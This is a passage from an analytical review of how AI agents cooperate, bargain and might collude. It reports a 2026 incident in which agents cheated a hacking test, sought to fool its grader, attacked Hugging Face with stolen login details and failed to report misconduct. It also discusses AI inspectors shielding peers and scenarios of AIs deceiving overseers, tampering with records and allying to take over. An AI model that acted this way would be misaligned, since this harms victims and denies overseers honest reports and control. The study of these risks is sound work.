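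A model might also treat its partner differently because of what it believes the partner is. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, separated this belief from the partner's actual behaviour. Two models played 20 rounds of a game in which each received 10 points per round and could put any number of them into a common pot. The software multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each point contributed returned 0.8 points to each player. If both contribute everything, each ends the round with 16 points instead of 10, but either could get 18 by contributing nothing while the other still contributes everything.

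GPT-4o always played Claude Sonnet 4, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick always played Alibaba's Qwen3. The researchers told each model that it was playing "another AI agent" in half of the games and falsely told it that it was playing itself in the other half. The table shows how the false claim changed the average contribution when both players had the same instructions.

| Model | Told to put the common good first | Given only the rules | Told to maximise its own score |
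|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | –2.3 | +0.5 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | –0.4 | +0.5 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | –1.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3 | –2.8 | +0.1 | +2.6 |

The paper's table and a later passage show that the score-maximising models contributed more, although one sentence reports that they too contributed less. These models may have reasoned that a copy would make the same choice, while the generous ones may have suspected that a copy would take advantage of them. But the effect was fragile. When the researchers reworded the instructions, stopped repeating the partner's name every round and no longer asked for reasoning, none of the 12 differences exceeded 0.7 points in either direction.

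No partner in the game was labelled as human, so the results don't show whether a model would treat another AI better than a person. There is also little sign that models behave differently with actual copies of themselves when they aren't told who their partner is. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, for example, Qwen sellers conceded about as much to other companies' models as to their own copies.

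### A shared taste for AI-written text

A model can favour other AIs without identifying them as AIs if it prefers the way they write. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models, including GPT-4, each wrote descriptions and acted as judges.

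The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, depending on the model, while people chose them 36% of the time. The models' preference for GPT-4's paper summaries may partly reflect better writing. In a small test for an earlier draft, Laurito and colleagues found that human research assistants also chose those summaries over the original ones 60% of the time.

This could mean that each model prefers its own writing, or that all the models prefer the same style. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the data to test this, comparing how often each model chose the AI's text when it had written that text and when another model had.

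| Item described | Judge's own text | Another model's text | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +1.3 |
| Papers | 60.5% | 61.5% | –1.0 |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% | +5.4 |

The average difference was 1.9 points, which is within the margin of error of zero. The analysis would have had a 97% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two models from the same company, did not especially favor each other's text either. The models' shared preference for AI writing was therefore many times larger than any preference for their own.

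Żatuchin contrasts this with an experiment by Tan and co-authors in which four models answered questions using two passages, one found by a search and one written by a model. The models favoured their own passages by about 15 points, but they favoured passages by a sister model almost as much. A passage that a model writes to answer a question will also usually agree with the answer the model would give anyway, so the models may have preferred the content and not the style. Such agreement could matter more than style in bargaining, because two agents with the same estimates of their prospects have less to dispute.

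A preference for AI-written text helps anyone who uses a model to write. The owner of the bicycle could have a model write her advertisement and then haggle herself. The choices were also between two descriptions of the same thing, with no price to negotiate, so they show which seller a buying agent might approach first but not whether it would reach a deal.

The order of the descriptions also mattered a great deal. In one combination, a Llama model chose the first description 92% of the time. Laurito and colleagues reduced this effect by showing every pair in both orders. In a market, however, the first seller to reply would have an advantage, as it did in Microsoft's simulated market.

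### Choosing the same answer without talking

Two copies of a language model may not make the same choice, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model asked to name a meeting place in New York answers "Grand Central" 80% of the time and "Times Square" 20% of the time. Two copies then match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. If another company's model gives the same answers 60% and 40% of the time, the two models match 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of the time. A person who knows the city might match the first model about as often.

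A pair could do better if both models recognised the problem and always gave the answer they thought most likely. Two copies would then always match, but so would the mixed pair, since both models favour Grand Central. Copies have the biggest advantage when no answer stands out, as with the nine equal levers, because they may share an arbitrary preference that other partners lack.

The 25 models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* had coordination rates between 62% and 85%, with no systematic differences between companies. These results fit the idea that training on similar text gives models similar expectations, but they don't show that models coordinate better with each other than with people.

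In the same comparison, a model's willingness to cooperate did not predict how much it demanded in bargaining. The models' demand ratios were mostly between 0.32 and 0.51. If these are shares of the total, almost any two of the models could both have received what they demanded, whether or not they came from the same company.

### Measuring similarity directly

Agents could also decide whether to cooperate based on a measurement of how similar they are. *Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) studies this idea in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Before the game, each player's program receives a single number for how different the two programs are. The program can then follow a rule such as "cooperate if the difference is small".

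If both players submit this rule, both programs cooperate. As with CliqueBot, neither player gains by switching to a program that always defects, because the measured difference would grow and the other program would defect too. But an extra comment in the code, which would make CliqueBot defect, would not affect a measure based on behaviour. Oesterheld and co-authors proved that this one number, the measured difference, can support the same cooperative outcomes as full access to each other's code, and showed that simple learning programs can find such outcomes.

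Kundu and colleagues later tested a related idea with language models, but they told the models how similar they were to each other. Outside the laboratory, someone would have to measure that similarity, and an agent that planned to defect would want the difference to look small.

Any two copies of a model would match perfectly in a comparison of weights, but copies with different instructions can bargain very differently, as they did in the car sale that Imas, Lee and Misra studied. A useful measure of similarity would also have to cover the instructions, which a firm may not want to reveal.

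### What chat training might do

Language models learn to talk by predicting text written mostly by people, rather than by inventing a code with a partner as the Hanabi agents did. Developers then train them to give answers that people like. This training resembles the method that worked best in Overcooked, where agents practised with an imitation of human play. It should make models better partners for people, and also more similar to each other because they learn from much the same writing.

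The evidence partly supports both effects. Models share a preference for AI-written text and coordinate at similar rates. They also follow human conventions. For example, GPT-5.4 typically offered people about 40 points out of 100, and people usually accepted. But cooperation rates vary widely between models, which shows that chat training doesn't make every model treat its partners the same way.

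The two effects also make it harder to tell why models agree with each other. An agreeable model should be easy for anyone to bargain with, and two of them should settle especially quickly, even if they have no special understanding of each other. In an early example from Facebook, the model that only imitated human conversations agreed with people almost as often as people did with each other, and it agreed with its own copy even more often. The market in which every agent ran on Claude Opus can't separate these causes either, because it had no human traders.

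To separate them, researchers could take one model, train some copies only with people and others only with each other, and then have each copy bargain with both kinds of copy and with people. If practising together made copies better partners specifically for each other, those copies would agree more often with each other but not with anyone else.

### Training groups of agents together

Developers now have practical reasons to train language models in groups, because several agents can share a large task. Anthropic's job advertisements suggest it is moving in this direction. Its listing for a *Research Engineer, Agents* is mainly about building and testing the software that agents work in, including how they communicate, and experience with multi-agent systems is optional.

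Another listing, for a *Staff+ Research Scientist, Multi-Agent*, puts more emphasis on joint training. It describes training Claude to work effectively and safely in large groups as "a challenging new area of reinforcement learning" (learning by trial and error from rewards). One example project is building practice environments that "train groups of Claudes how to solve problems together efficiently". The company also wants applicants with an appreciation of incentives, so it apparently doesn't expect cooperation to happen automatically.

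An advertisement shows what a company plans to work on, but we can't infer from it what the company's current models have learned. If such training succeeds, the resulting agents may differ from the models in most experiments so far, which learned mainly from human text and feedback. Agents that practise with each other and are rewarded for speed have a reason to develop shortcuts that only they understand, as the Hanabi agents did with their hints.

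Whether this would help them bargain depends on the practice tasks. If a group of Claudes always shares one reward, its members can learn to divide work and pass on information without facing a partner with opposing interests. They might then treat the buyer's agent as a colleague and tell it that the seller would accept $40. If the tasks include conflicts of interest, they might learn to haggle with each other efficiently.

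Developers can influence how well such agents work with people. Facebook's researchers kept their negotiating agents' English readable partly by continuing to train them on human conversations. Including human partners, or good imitations of them, in group training might have a similar effect, though this would take extra time and might make the group slower at its own tasks.

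## Cases of unplanned coordination, and the risks of collusion and conflict

AI agents sometimes work together when their developer wants them to work alone. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents wrote to each other during a test that each was supposed to take alone. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The case shows that agents can quickly organise themselves in large numbers, but these agents had far less to bargain over than a buyer and a seller do.

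### The Hugging Face incident

The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and written reasoning.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a program through a particular weakness. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the weakness can't be used to break in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where others could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July,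 the total had passed 70,000 messages and files.

About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Greenblatt (2026) notes that the agents found a universal way to cheat within four hours. However, they believed that a grader would read the record of their actions and reject any flag they had obtained by cheating. They spent the following days looking for ways to fool this grader, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how it worked. METR believes that OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed just by submitting their flags.

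### Roles and rules

About ten hours after the message board began, an agent with the same task as its founder arrived with a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the newcomer then gave out hundreds of assignments. METR estimates that the newcomer sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents often passed parts of their work on to others, and 9 of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that originated with the newcomer. Other agents later directed the attack on Hugging Face and divided it into "lanes".

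The agents also made rules for sharing files and tools. A file could have an owner, and an agent could post HOLD to ask others to wait or VETO to object to a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate had a backup, but only the owner was supposed to write the file. The teammate announced a countdown and restored the file after receiving no veto. The owner later thanked the teammate.

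These rules did not always work. One agent proposed a riskier plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody answered. Another complained that somebody had overwritten its files despite its HOLD.

An agent could also veto a proposal on ethical grounds. One agent asked the board for consent to email a researcher about access to private data. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent dropped the idea, though the agents were still using computers they had broken into.

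After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had published the keys needed to check their signatures and had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

Similar training may have made all this easier. METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own, perhaps because the sender and the reader were copies of the same model with similar tasks. The agents may also have had practice. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training runs started an earlier message board in May, when one left a note asking for a missing file. The research model behind most of the July activity was in training during that period. An OpenAI researcher also told METR that the agents had learned to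 collaborate with other agents in certain cases.

The agents may therefore resemble the Hanabi players that did well with their training partners, but nobody has compared them with similar models that lacked this practice. METR also mentions reports that other companies' agents had improvised message boards, so OpenAI's training may not be the only cause.

### How much the agents bargained

Most of the agents had the same goal. A general way to fool the grader would have helped all of them, and an agent that found one lost little by sharing it. In the bicycle sale, by contrast, every extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer. METR found only a few explicit trades on the board. In one, two agents each agreed to keep a program running for the other in case either crashed.

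The agents did have conflicting interests over risky experiments. An agent could get some information only if it was willing to fail its own task. All the others would benefit from the result, but each had a reason to let another agent take the risk.

Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of passing. An experiment would end its run but raise the chances of 300 other agents by 1 percentage point each. On average, the group would gain 300 × 0.01 = 3 passes and lose the first agent's 0.4. An agent that cared only about its own score would still refuse to run the experiment unless the others could compensate it, and these agents had little to offer.

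To solve this, they looked for volunteers with almost nothing to lose. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who approached agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets. Recruiters also argued that some agents had no chance of passing because they had already seen their flag in a way the grader would reject. If such an agent has a 1% chance of passing, it gives up only that 1% by volunteering, so even slight concern for the others is enough reason to do it.

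One agent promised to run an experiment of this kind and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another told it to "please honor commit", because it had no score left to lose and the result would help hundreds. The reluctant agent cited fairness and the value to the others, and apparently went ahead, although METR is not certain. This is a rare example of an agent deciding whether to keep an unenforced promise against its own interest.

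The agents did not always put the group first. The agent that had proposed one of these types of experiment prepared its own version, then deleted it minutes before finishing its task because it decided the information was not worth the risk to its own result.

METR also had AI agents classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several reasons, and the table shows the main ones.

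| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared tools or login details | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents or returning a favour | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully. If they are roughly right, nearly all the agents expected to learn something useful for their own task, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. METR noticed no agents that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing. But contributing took little effort for most of them, so this does not show that they would have shared a limited prize fairly.

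GPT-5.6 Sol behaved differently in Andon Labs' vending simulation, where it could gain by breaking its own price agreement and immediately broke it. On the message board, copies of Sol had little to gain by cheating the others. This contrast suggests that shared interests mattered more than any general loyalty among AIs, though Sol made up only a small part of the group that attacked Hugging Face.

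About 500 agents used the board but did not join the attack. Few of them seem to have refused. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part, so at most about 50 of the 500 were in this group. Many of the others may have stopped running before the attack or arrived after it. METR does describe one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it.

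No people took part in the discussion, and METR describes no agent that offered a person a deal. Agents came closest when they asked the owners of private datasets for access, which a few of them received. METR's search of the records found between three and six agents that considered reporting the misconduct to a human, but none did. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone. Their failure to report is worrying for safety, but it does not show that they would have found people harder to bargain with than other agents. There was also no group of people in the same situation to compare them with, and people with a shared problem and a message board might have organised themselves too.

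### Disagreement over what the incident means

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and perhaps the last one we will get. A reader commenting on the post suggested a simpler explanation, that an AI trying very hard to complete a task may find it useful to communicate, hide information and influence the grader.

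Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, also gave a fairly mild description before METR's report appeared. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was finding out what it could do, somewhat cautiously. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

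These views are compatible because agents can cause serious harm together without wanting power or wishing anyone ill. Many of these agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but their ethical doubts rarely stopped them. This matters for takeover because AI systems might also ignore limits together when more is at stake. However, METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances.

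The incident is weaker evidence that AIs with different goals would cooperate. OpenAI had given all these agents much the same goal, so they never had to agree on how to divide control or resources, which an alliance of misaligned AIs might have to do.

It is also unclear how well the agents' cooperation worked. They built tools and gathered information that a single agent probably could not have, but by 13 July they had not found a general way past the grader they imagined. METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Early on 12 July, many agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same time. METR thinks something outside the group probably ended their runs, so nobody knows what they would have achieved with more time.

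The investigators also relied on AI to read more than a thousand very long records, and they warn that this may have made the agents seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that, except where noted, nothing important to the conclusions was removed.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Whether easier agreement between AIs is dangerous depends on what they would do if they didn't agree. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure.

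| Failure | What happens | Examples they list |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to cooperate | Incompatible strategies, limited interactions |
| Conflict | Agents with different goals fail to cooperate | Social dilemmas, military uses, extortion |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate where people want them to compete | Markets, hidden messages |

Easier agreement should reduce miscoordination. The agent whose files were overwritten would have benefited if everyone had reliably followed the same rule about a HOLD. But agents that readily accept each other's conclusions can also all make the same mistake. Hundreds of agents worked for days to fool a grader that did not exist because they shared a false belief about how the test worked. Hammond and colleagues treat such correlated failures among similar agents as a separate problem.

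Conflict should also become less common if agents can find and keep agreements more easily. Suppose two companies' agents both need the same machine tonight, and each can block the other's work. If neither gives way, both companies lose $1,000. If the agents can agree that one goes first and pays the other $200 for waiting, both companies may be better off. Making each agent loyal to its own company does not prevent the conflict, because the companies' interests conflict.

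The ability to make binding commitments can also encourage threats. Suppose an agent threatens to publish a firm's private files unless the firm pays $1,000. Publishing them would cost the firm $5,000 and the agent $50. If the agent can change its mind, the firm can refuse to pay, because carrying out the threat would only lose the agent money. If the agent can bind itself to publish, the firm does better by paying. Agreeing quickly prevents the damage but makes the next threat more attractive. Hammond and colleagues include extortion and mistaken commitments among the risks of stronger commitment. Easier agreement therefore reduces conflict most safely when it comes from better information or trust rather than more convincing threats.

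Easier agreement increases the risk of collusion. AIs could collude to keep prices high, or when one is assigned to check another. An AI inspector is useful only if it reports misconduct, but the agent it inspects may benefit if it doesn't.

METR faced this problem in its own investigation, because it used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse records that included misconduct by other copies of Sol. In one case, an agent had used stolen login details to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description. The AI that summarised the case did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second AI to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated how serious the behaviour was, partly because other agents had approved it.

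METR saw no sign that either AI was lying on purpose, but could not rule out that its AI analysts had deceived it. It found that Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. METR did not compare this with how Sol treats a person's account. If Sol would do the same with a person, it is a poor inspector in general, but if it does so only for other AIs, human inspectors would have a special advantage. Anyone who plans to have AI systems supervise each other would need to know which is true.

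### How experts rate these risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a late-2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk, including risks from interactions between agents. The survey used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause different levels of harm, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion.

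Multi-agent risks were not among the five that the experts considered most severe. Dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers or states shared the highest average severity, at 3.49. The other three were weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and false information. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition if organisations and governments continued as they were. They put the chance at more than 5% for each of the 24 risks, including multi-agent risks, even if people took practical steps to reduce it.

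These percentages are averages of personal beliefs, not measured frequencies. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the definitions could move some risks above or below their 10% reference level. The definition of a catastrophe also covers very different events. If trading agents caused a market crash that cost $150 billion, it would count even if nobody died.

The ranking also depends on how the experts sorted overlapping risks. An attack like the one on Hugging Face could count as a multi-agent risk because the agents worked together, but it could equally count under dangerous capabilities, which include harm from misaligned systems with skills such as hacking. Multi-agent risks may therefore rank lower than they would if they included every harm involving several agents. The experts gave their ratings months before the Hugging Face attack, and some might answer differently now.

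## The argument that AI systems would ally against humans

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had much the same goal. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) makes the bolder claim that AIs with different goals would also side with each other against people. He imagines a world with twenty superintelligences (AIs far more capable than people at almost everything) and expects that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". One reason he gives is that people can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, so they can't take part in agreements that depend on it.

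Yudkowsky makes this claim in a single sentence. Spelled out, it seems to need six premises:

1. Several superintelligences exist at once, and none can easily defeat all the others.
2. None of them cares enough about people to take their side.
3. Each expects to gain more from an alliance with the other AIs than from helping people or staying neutral.
4. The AIs can make agreements with each other that hold.
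5. People can't join those agreements.
6. Together, the AIs are strong enough to overcome human resistance.

If the first premise fails because one AI is much stronger than the rest, people may be in just as much danger, but from a single system rather than an alliance.

### Rivals with something to gain

AIs that don't share human goals probably don't share each other's goals either. An AI whose goal is to turn the world into paperclips would compete for metal with one whose goal is to turn it into staples, so each is a threat to the other.

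In an online debate, Yudkowsky replied that allies don't need similar goals, only something to gain from cooperating. Suppose people may soon switch off two AIs. Each AI values controlling the world at 1, and values either being switched off or losing control to the other AI at 0. If they get rid of the people and then toss a coin for control, each can expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, compared with 0 if it is switched off.

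The alliance stops being attractive only if the AIs' goals are nearly opposite. If one wants as many paperclips as possible and the other as few as possible, each might value the other's victory at –1. The coin toss is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (–1) = 0, no better than being switched off.

This calculation assumes that the loser of the toss accepts the result. One critic expected any such alliance to last only until one AI could easily overpower the other. An AI that thinks it has a 90% chance of being the victim would value the alliance at 0.1 instead of 0.5. The alliance would still be worth something to it, but people could more easily offer it something better. The third premise therefore depends partly on the fourth, because an alliance is worth less to an AI that expects its partner to betray it.

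The same critic doubted the second premise. Among twenty AIs, he thought, some would probably be at least partly on people's side and could form a coalition around that shared interest. He compared these AIs to the Allies in the Second World War and the others to the Axis powers, which he thought would have fought each other had they won. Another participant pointed out that the Soviet Union, which was not a democracy, did much of the fighting that defeated Germany. So the war shows, as Yudkowsky argues, that coalitions can form between parties with very different goals.

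### Agreements that people cannot check

*AGI Ruin* illustrates the fourth and fifth premises with two AIs that people try to play off against each other. One designs microscopic machines, and the other checks the designs for danger. The designer secretly wants staples, and the checker secretly wants paperclips. The designer can commit itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets a dangerous design through, without needing to know what the checker wants. The checker accepts if it can verify the commitment. Yudkowsky thinks verifying it would take more than human intelligence.

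He also gives a version that doesn't depend on unusual reasoning about commitments. The designer could hide code in its design for a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between itself and the checker. A sufficiently capable checker would understand the code and approve it, while a human inspector would see nothing wrong. Both versions rely on the abilities, discussed earlier, to read another program's code and to merge two sets of goals.

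Yudkowsky adds that if people understood AIs well enough to join such a deal, they would have little need for rival AIs. They could bargain with a single AI, or build one that they knew would cooperate with them.

But people often make deals with parties they don't understand. A customer can't inspect a company's intentions, but she can rely on a court or on a payment service that holds her money until the goods arrive. The fifth premise therefore also assumes that no human institution could enforce an agreement with a superintelligence. One reader of the essay suggested that if AIs improved slowly, they would develop under human laws and customs and might keep following them. Another reader replied that AIs would obey the law while they were weak, but once they were collectively stronger than people, they could agree on new rules that left people out.

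### Powerful parties that talk more often

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, finds the arguments about reading code plausible but unnecessary. He thinks powerful parties tend to leave out weak ones because the powerful communicate with each other faster and more often. Each round of talks is another chance to protect one's interests, and the weak party misses most of them. He sees this among oligarchs who hate each other but cooperate to exploit the rest of the country, and among ruthless executives who unite against outsiders.

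His main example is a tribe whose land two industrial nations want to colonise. The nations hate each other more than they hate the tribe, so a tribesman tries to profit from their rivalry. He offers to show one nation where to find valuable resources and to help it trap the other, in return for protection.

The tribe's offer is good, and the nation seriously considers it. But the nation meets its enemy many times before it next meets the tribe, and the two nations understand each other's hints. In one of these meetings, the nation gains an advantage by mentioning that the tribe dislikes the enemy. The enemy begins to suspect a trap, which makes the trap less valuable. Once the enemy works out what the tribe offered, it makes a better offer, and the two nations join forces against the tribe.

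Suppose the tribe's offer is worth 10 to the first nation and would leave the second nation 14 worse off. The second nation can pay the first 12 to refuse and still be better off. The tribe could have offered 15, more than the second nation would pay to stop the deal, but by the time it hears about the counteroffer, the nations have already signed. A weak party can therefore lose even when it has the most to offer. Two AIs might similarly exchange thousands of proposals while waiting for a person to answer one.

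A critic objected that colonisers mostly competed with each other, and that local peoples often took sides. Ruthenis asked how often this had left the colonised better off. The critic agreed that it generally hadn't, but said that outcomes varied a lot. In North America, the Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot, and which colonisers a people allied with seems to have mattered.

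European governments talked to each other constantly and still fought many wars, so frequent contact doesn't remove private information or commitment problems. This history is evidence against the prediction that the powerful will ally. But the wars did not save most of the colonised peoples, so the weak can't rely on conflict among the powerful to protect them.

People could make up for their slowness by sending an AI to negotiate for them. It could answer as quickly as the other AIs, but the people it represents would have to trust it not to join the other side.

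### Making collusion difficult

The engineer Eric Drexler argues that people can prevent AIs from colluding by controlling how they work together. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he contrasts conditions that help collusion with conditions that hinder it.

| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|
| Only a few systems need to take part | Many systems need to take part |
| It can succeed even if some refuse | One refusal is enough to ruin it |
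| The systems have similar histories and goals | They have different histories and conflicting goals |
| Any system can contact any other | Information flows only through a few channels |
| They interact repeatedly and see what the others do | Each makes a single decision and sees little |
| They all know that these conditions hold | They know little about their situation |

Drexler thinks developers have practical reasons to choose conditions that make collusion between AI systems harder. Several different systems could compete to propose plans, and others could compete to find faults in them. People would choose a plan, specialised agents would carry it out, and other systems would monitor the work. A system whose task is to find faults succeeds by exposing bad plans, so it has a reason to betray any conspiracy.

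Limited memory would also make collusion harder. One participant in a debate about collusion described an AI that checks the next five minutes of a hospital patient's treatment and, milliseconds later, assesses whether a building is structurally sound, with no memory of the patient. Such a system would find it hard to return a favour because it wouldn't remember receiving one.

The value of extra checkers depends on how different they are. Suppose each of twenty checkers has a 20% chance of reporting a dangerous plan. The chance that all of them stay silent is about 1% (0.8<sup>20</sup>) if they decide independently, but 80% if they are copies that always make the same choice. Drexler accepts that for some purposes, people should treat many copies as a single source of information.

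Another reader objected that dictators keep their inner circles small because a large circle makes it easier to gather enough people for a coup. Drexler replied that large conspiracies are more likely to include someone who defects. Who is right depends on how many supporters a plot needs. If ten are enough, plotters have a better chance of finding them among a hundred people than among twelve. Adding more AI checkers therefore makes collusion harder only if a single honest report can stop it.

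Yudkowsky thought it was hubris to expect twenty entities much smarter than us to act against each other when they would all do better by cooperating. He argued that each could estimate how the others were likely to think, and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return. Drexler answered that he claimed only that some arrangements of AIs would not collude, so Yudkowsky would need something close to a proof that every arrangement would in order to dismiss the whole approach.

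Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to find such a proof, and he agreed that some possible set of superintelligences would fail to cooperate. He doubted that developers could produce such a set with current training methods before it was too late. He found it more plausible that weaker AIs would fail to cooperate, but asked how people could use them to prevent a disaster when someone built stronger AIs six months later.

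Drexler replied that systems with limited time and resources could still be excellent at engineering, planning and testing defences with simulated attacks. People could use them to build strong defences first, so that more powerful AIs could do little harm whatever they planned. Yudkowsky preferred to build one AI that thought only about a single engineering problem. AIs that watch each other for deception have to understand deception, and he considered that knowledge dangerous in itself.

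By the end, they disagreed less about whether every group of AIs would collude than about whether AIs weak enough for people to keep apart would be strong enough to protect people. Drexler also assumes that developers can control what information each system receives, which OpenAI failed to do with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The incident doesn't refute his proposal, because most of those agents were copies of one model and could freely contact each other, and Drexler's table lists both as conditions that make collusion easier. It does show that a developer can create those conditions by accident.

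### The treaty in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), describes in detail how AIs might form an alliance. In one of its two endings, an American AI called Agent-5 and a Chinese AI called DeepCent-2 secretly pursue their own goals. In 2028, they agree to support each other against humans. Each then convinces its own country's leaders that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both countries give their AIs more control over the military.

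In 2029, the AIs propose a peace treaty under which both countries will replace them with a new AI, Consensus-1. The two AIs design it together, and it serves their goals, though the governments believe that it will serve both countries' people. In 2030, it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

The treaty is supposed to work without trust. Both countries gradually replace the chips that run their old AIs with chips that run Consensus-1. If one side breaks the deal when the replacement is 30% complete, it must fight the 30% of its own machines that already enforce the treaty, as well as all of the other side's machines. Cheating therefore becomes more dangerous as the replacement goes on. This protection doesn't exist at the beginning, but neither side has given anything up yet.

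In the other ending, the American AI, Safer-4, is loyal to its developers. DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China, and the two AIs divide the resources of space according to their power, so Safer-4 gets most of them. They hide this deal behind a public treaty that both governments like. The AIs reach agreement as easily as in the first ending, but some people benefit because one of the negotiators is on their side, so an alliance between AIs is not always an alliance against all humans.

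This ending also contains an example of what Drexler recommends. The developers cut off the memory shared by copies of an earlier AI, Agent-4, and question the copies separately. The copies all claim that their research is too complicated for people to understand, but they contradict each other under more detailed questioning.

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the scenario as their best guess, but only one of many possible futures. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. These exercises and comments can help show whether the steps of the argument fit together. But the AIs in the story agree because the writers decided they would, so the treaty illustrates the argument but is not evidence for it.

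Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, finds the cooperation between Agent-5 and the Chinese AI implausible because negotiation is difficult and one of them is much stronger. In Fearon's model, however, unequal strength changes the split without ruling out a deal. In the earlier disputed-prize example, raising A's chance of winning from 60% to 90% would move the acceptable range for A's share from 50–70 to 80–100 without narrowing it. A growing lead is a bigger problem, because an AI that will soon be much stronger may prefer to wait, or may break the deal later. Gatlen also expects an AI to be reluctant to build a successor unless it is sure of the successor's goals. This reluctance could be a serious obstacle to Consensus-1, which has to satisfy two AIs that distrust each other.

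A follow-up story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), has three leading American companies instead of one. Agent-4 arranges for Chinese hackers to steal a copy of itself, then joins a Chinese AI in something like a corporate merger. Meanwhile, the American government has Agent-4 and a rival company's AI, Elara-3, test each other for misalignment. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and draws attention to whatever looks suspicious about Elara-3. The human experts can't be sure what the tests show, but the President decides the risk is too great and orders Agent-4 shut down in the United States. In this story, AIs ally with each other but also expose each other, and people benefit from the rivalry only because they act on uncertain evidence.

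### Which premises researchers can test

Researchers can't observe superintelligences, but they can test some of the same behaviour on a smaller scale.

| Premise | What present systems can show | What depends on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Several superintelligences exist at once | Very little, apart from how close leading developers are to each other | Whether one AI would pull far ahead |
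| None takes people's side | Whether models report other AIs' misconduct to people | Whether much more capable AIs would keep the same loyalties |
| Each gains more by allying with other AIs | Whether models leave a person out of a deal when it pays | What an alliance would be worth to AIs that could take over |
| The AIs' agreements hold | Whether models can check and keep promises to each other | Whether AIs could verify each other's intentions from their code |
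| People can't join | Whether people can follow and enforce agreements between today's agents | Whether agreements would become too complex for people to check |
| The AIs can overcome human resistance | How well models perform particular dangerous tasks | Whether their combined abilities would be enough for a takeover |

Evidence from present models can more easily strengthen the argument than weaken it. For example, the models that Tewolde and colleagues tested cooperated most when the researchers' software enforced the models' contracts. The fourth premise would look much stronger if today's models could reliably enforce their own agreements, but their failure to do so hardly weakens it, because Yudkowsky himself thinks weaker AIs might not cooperate.

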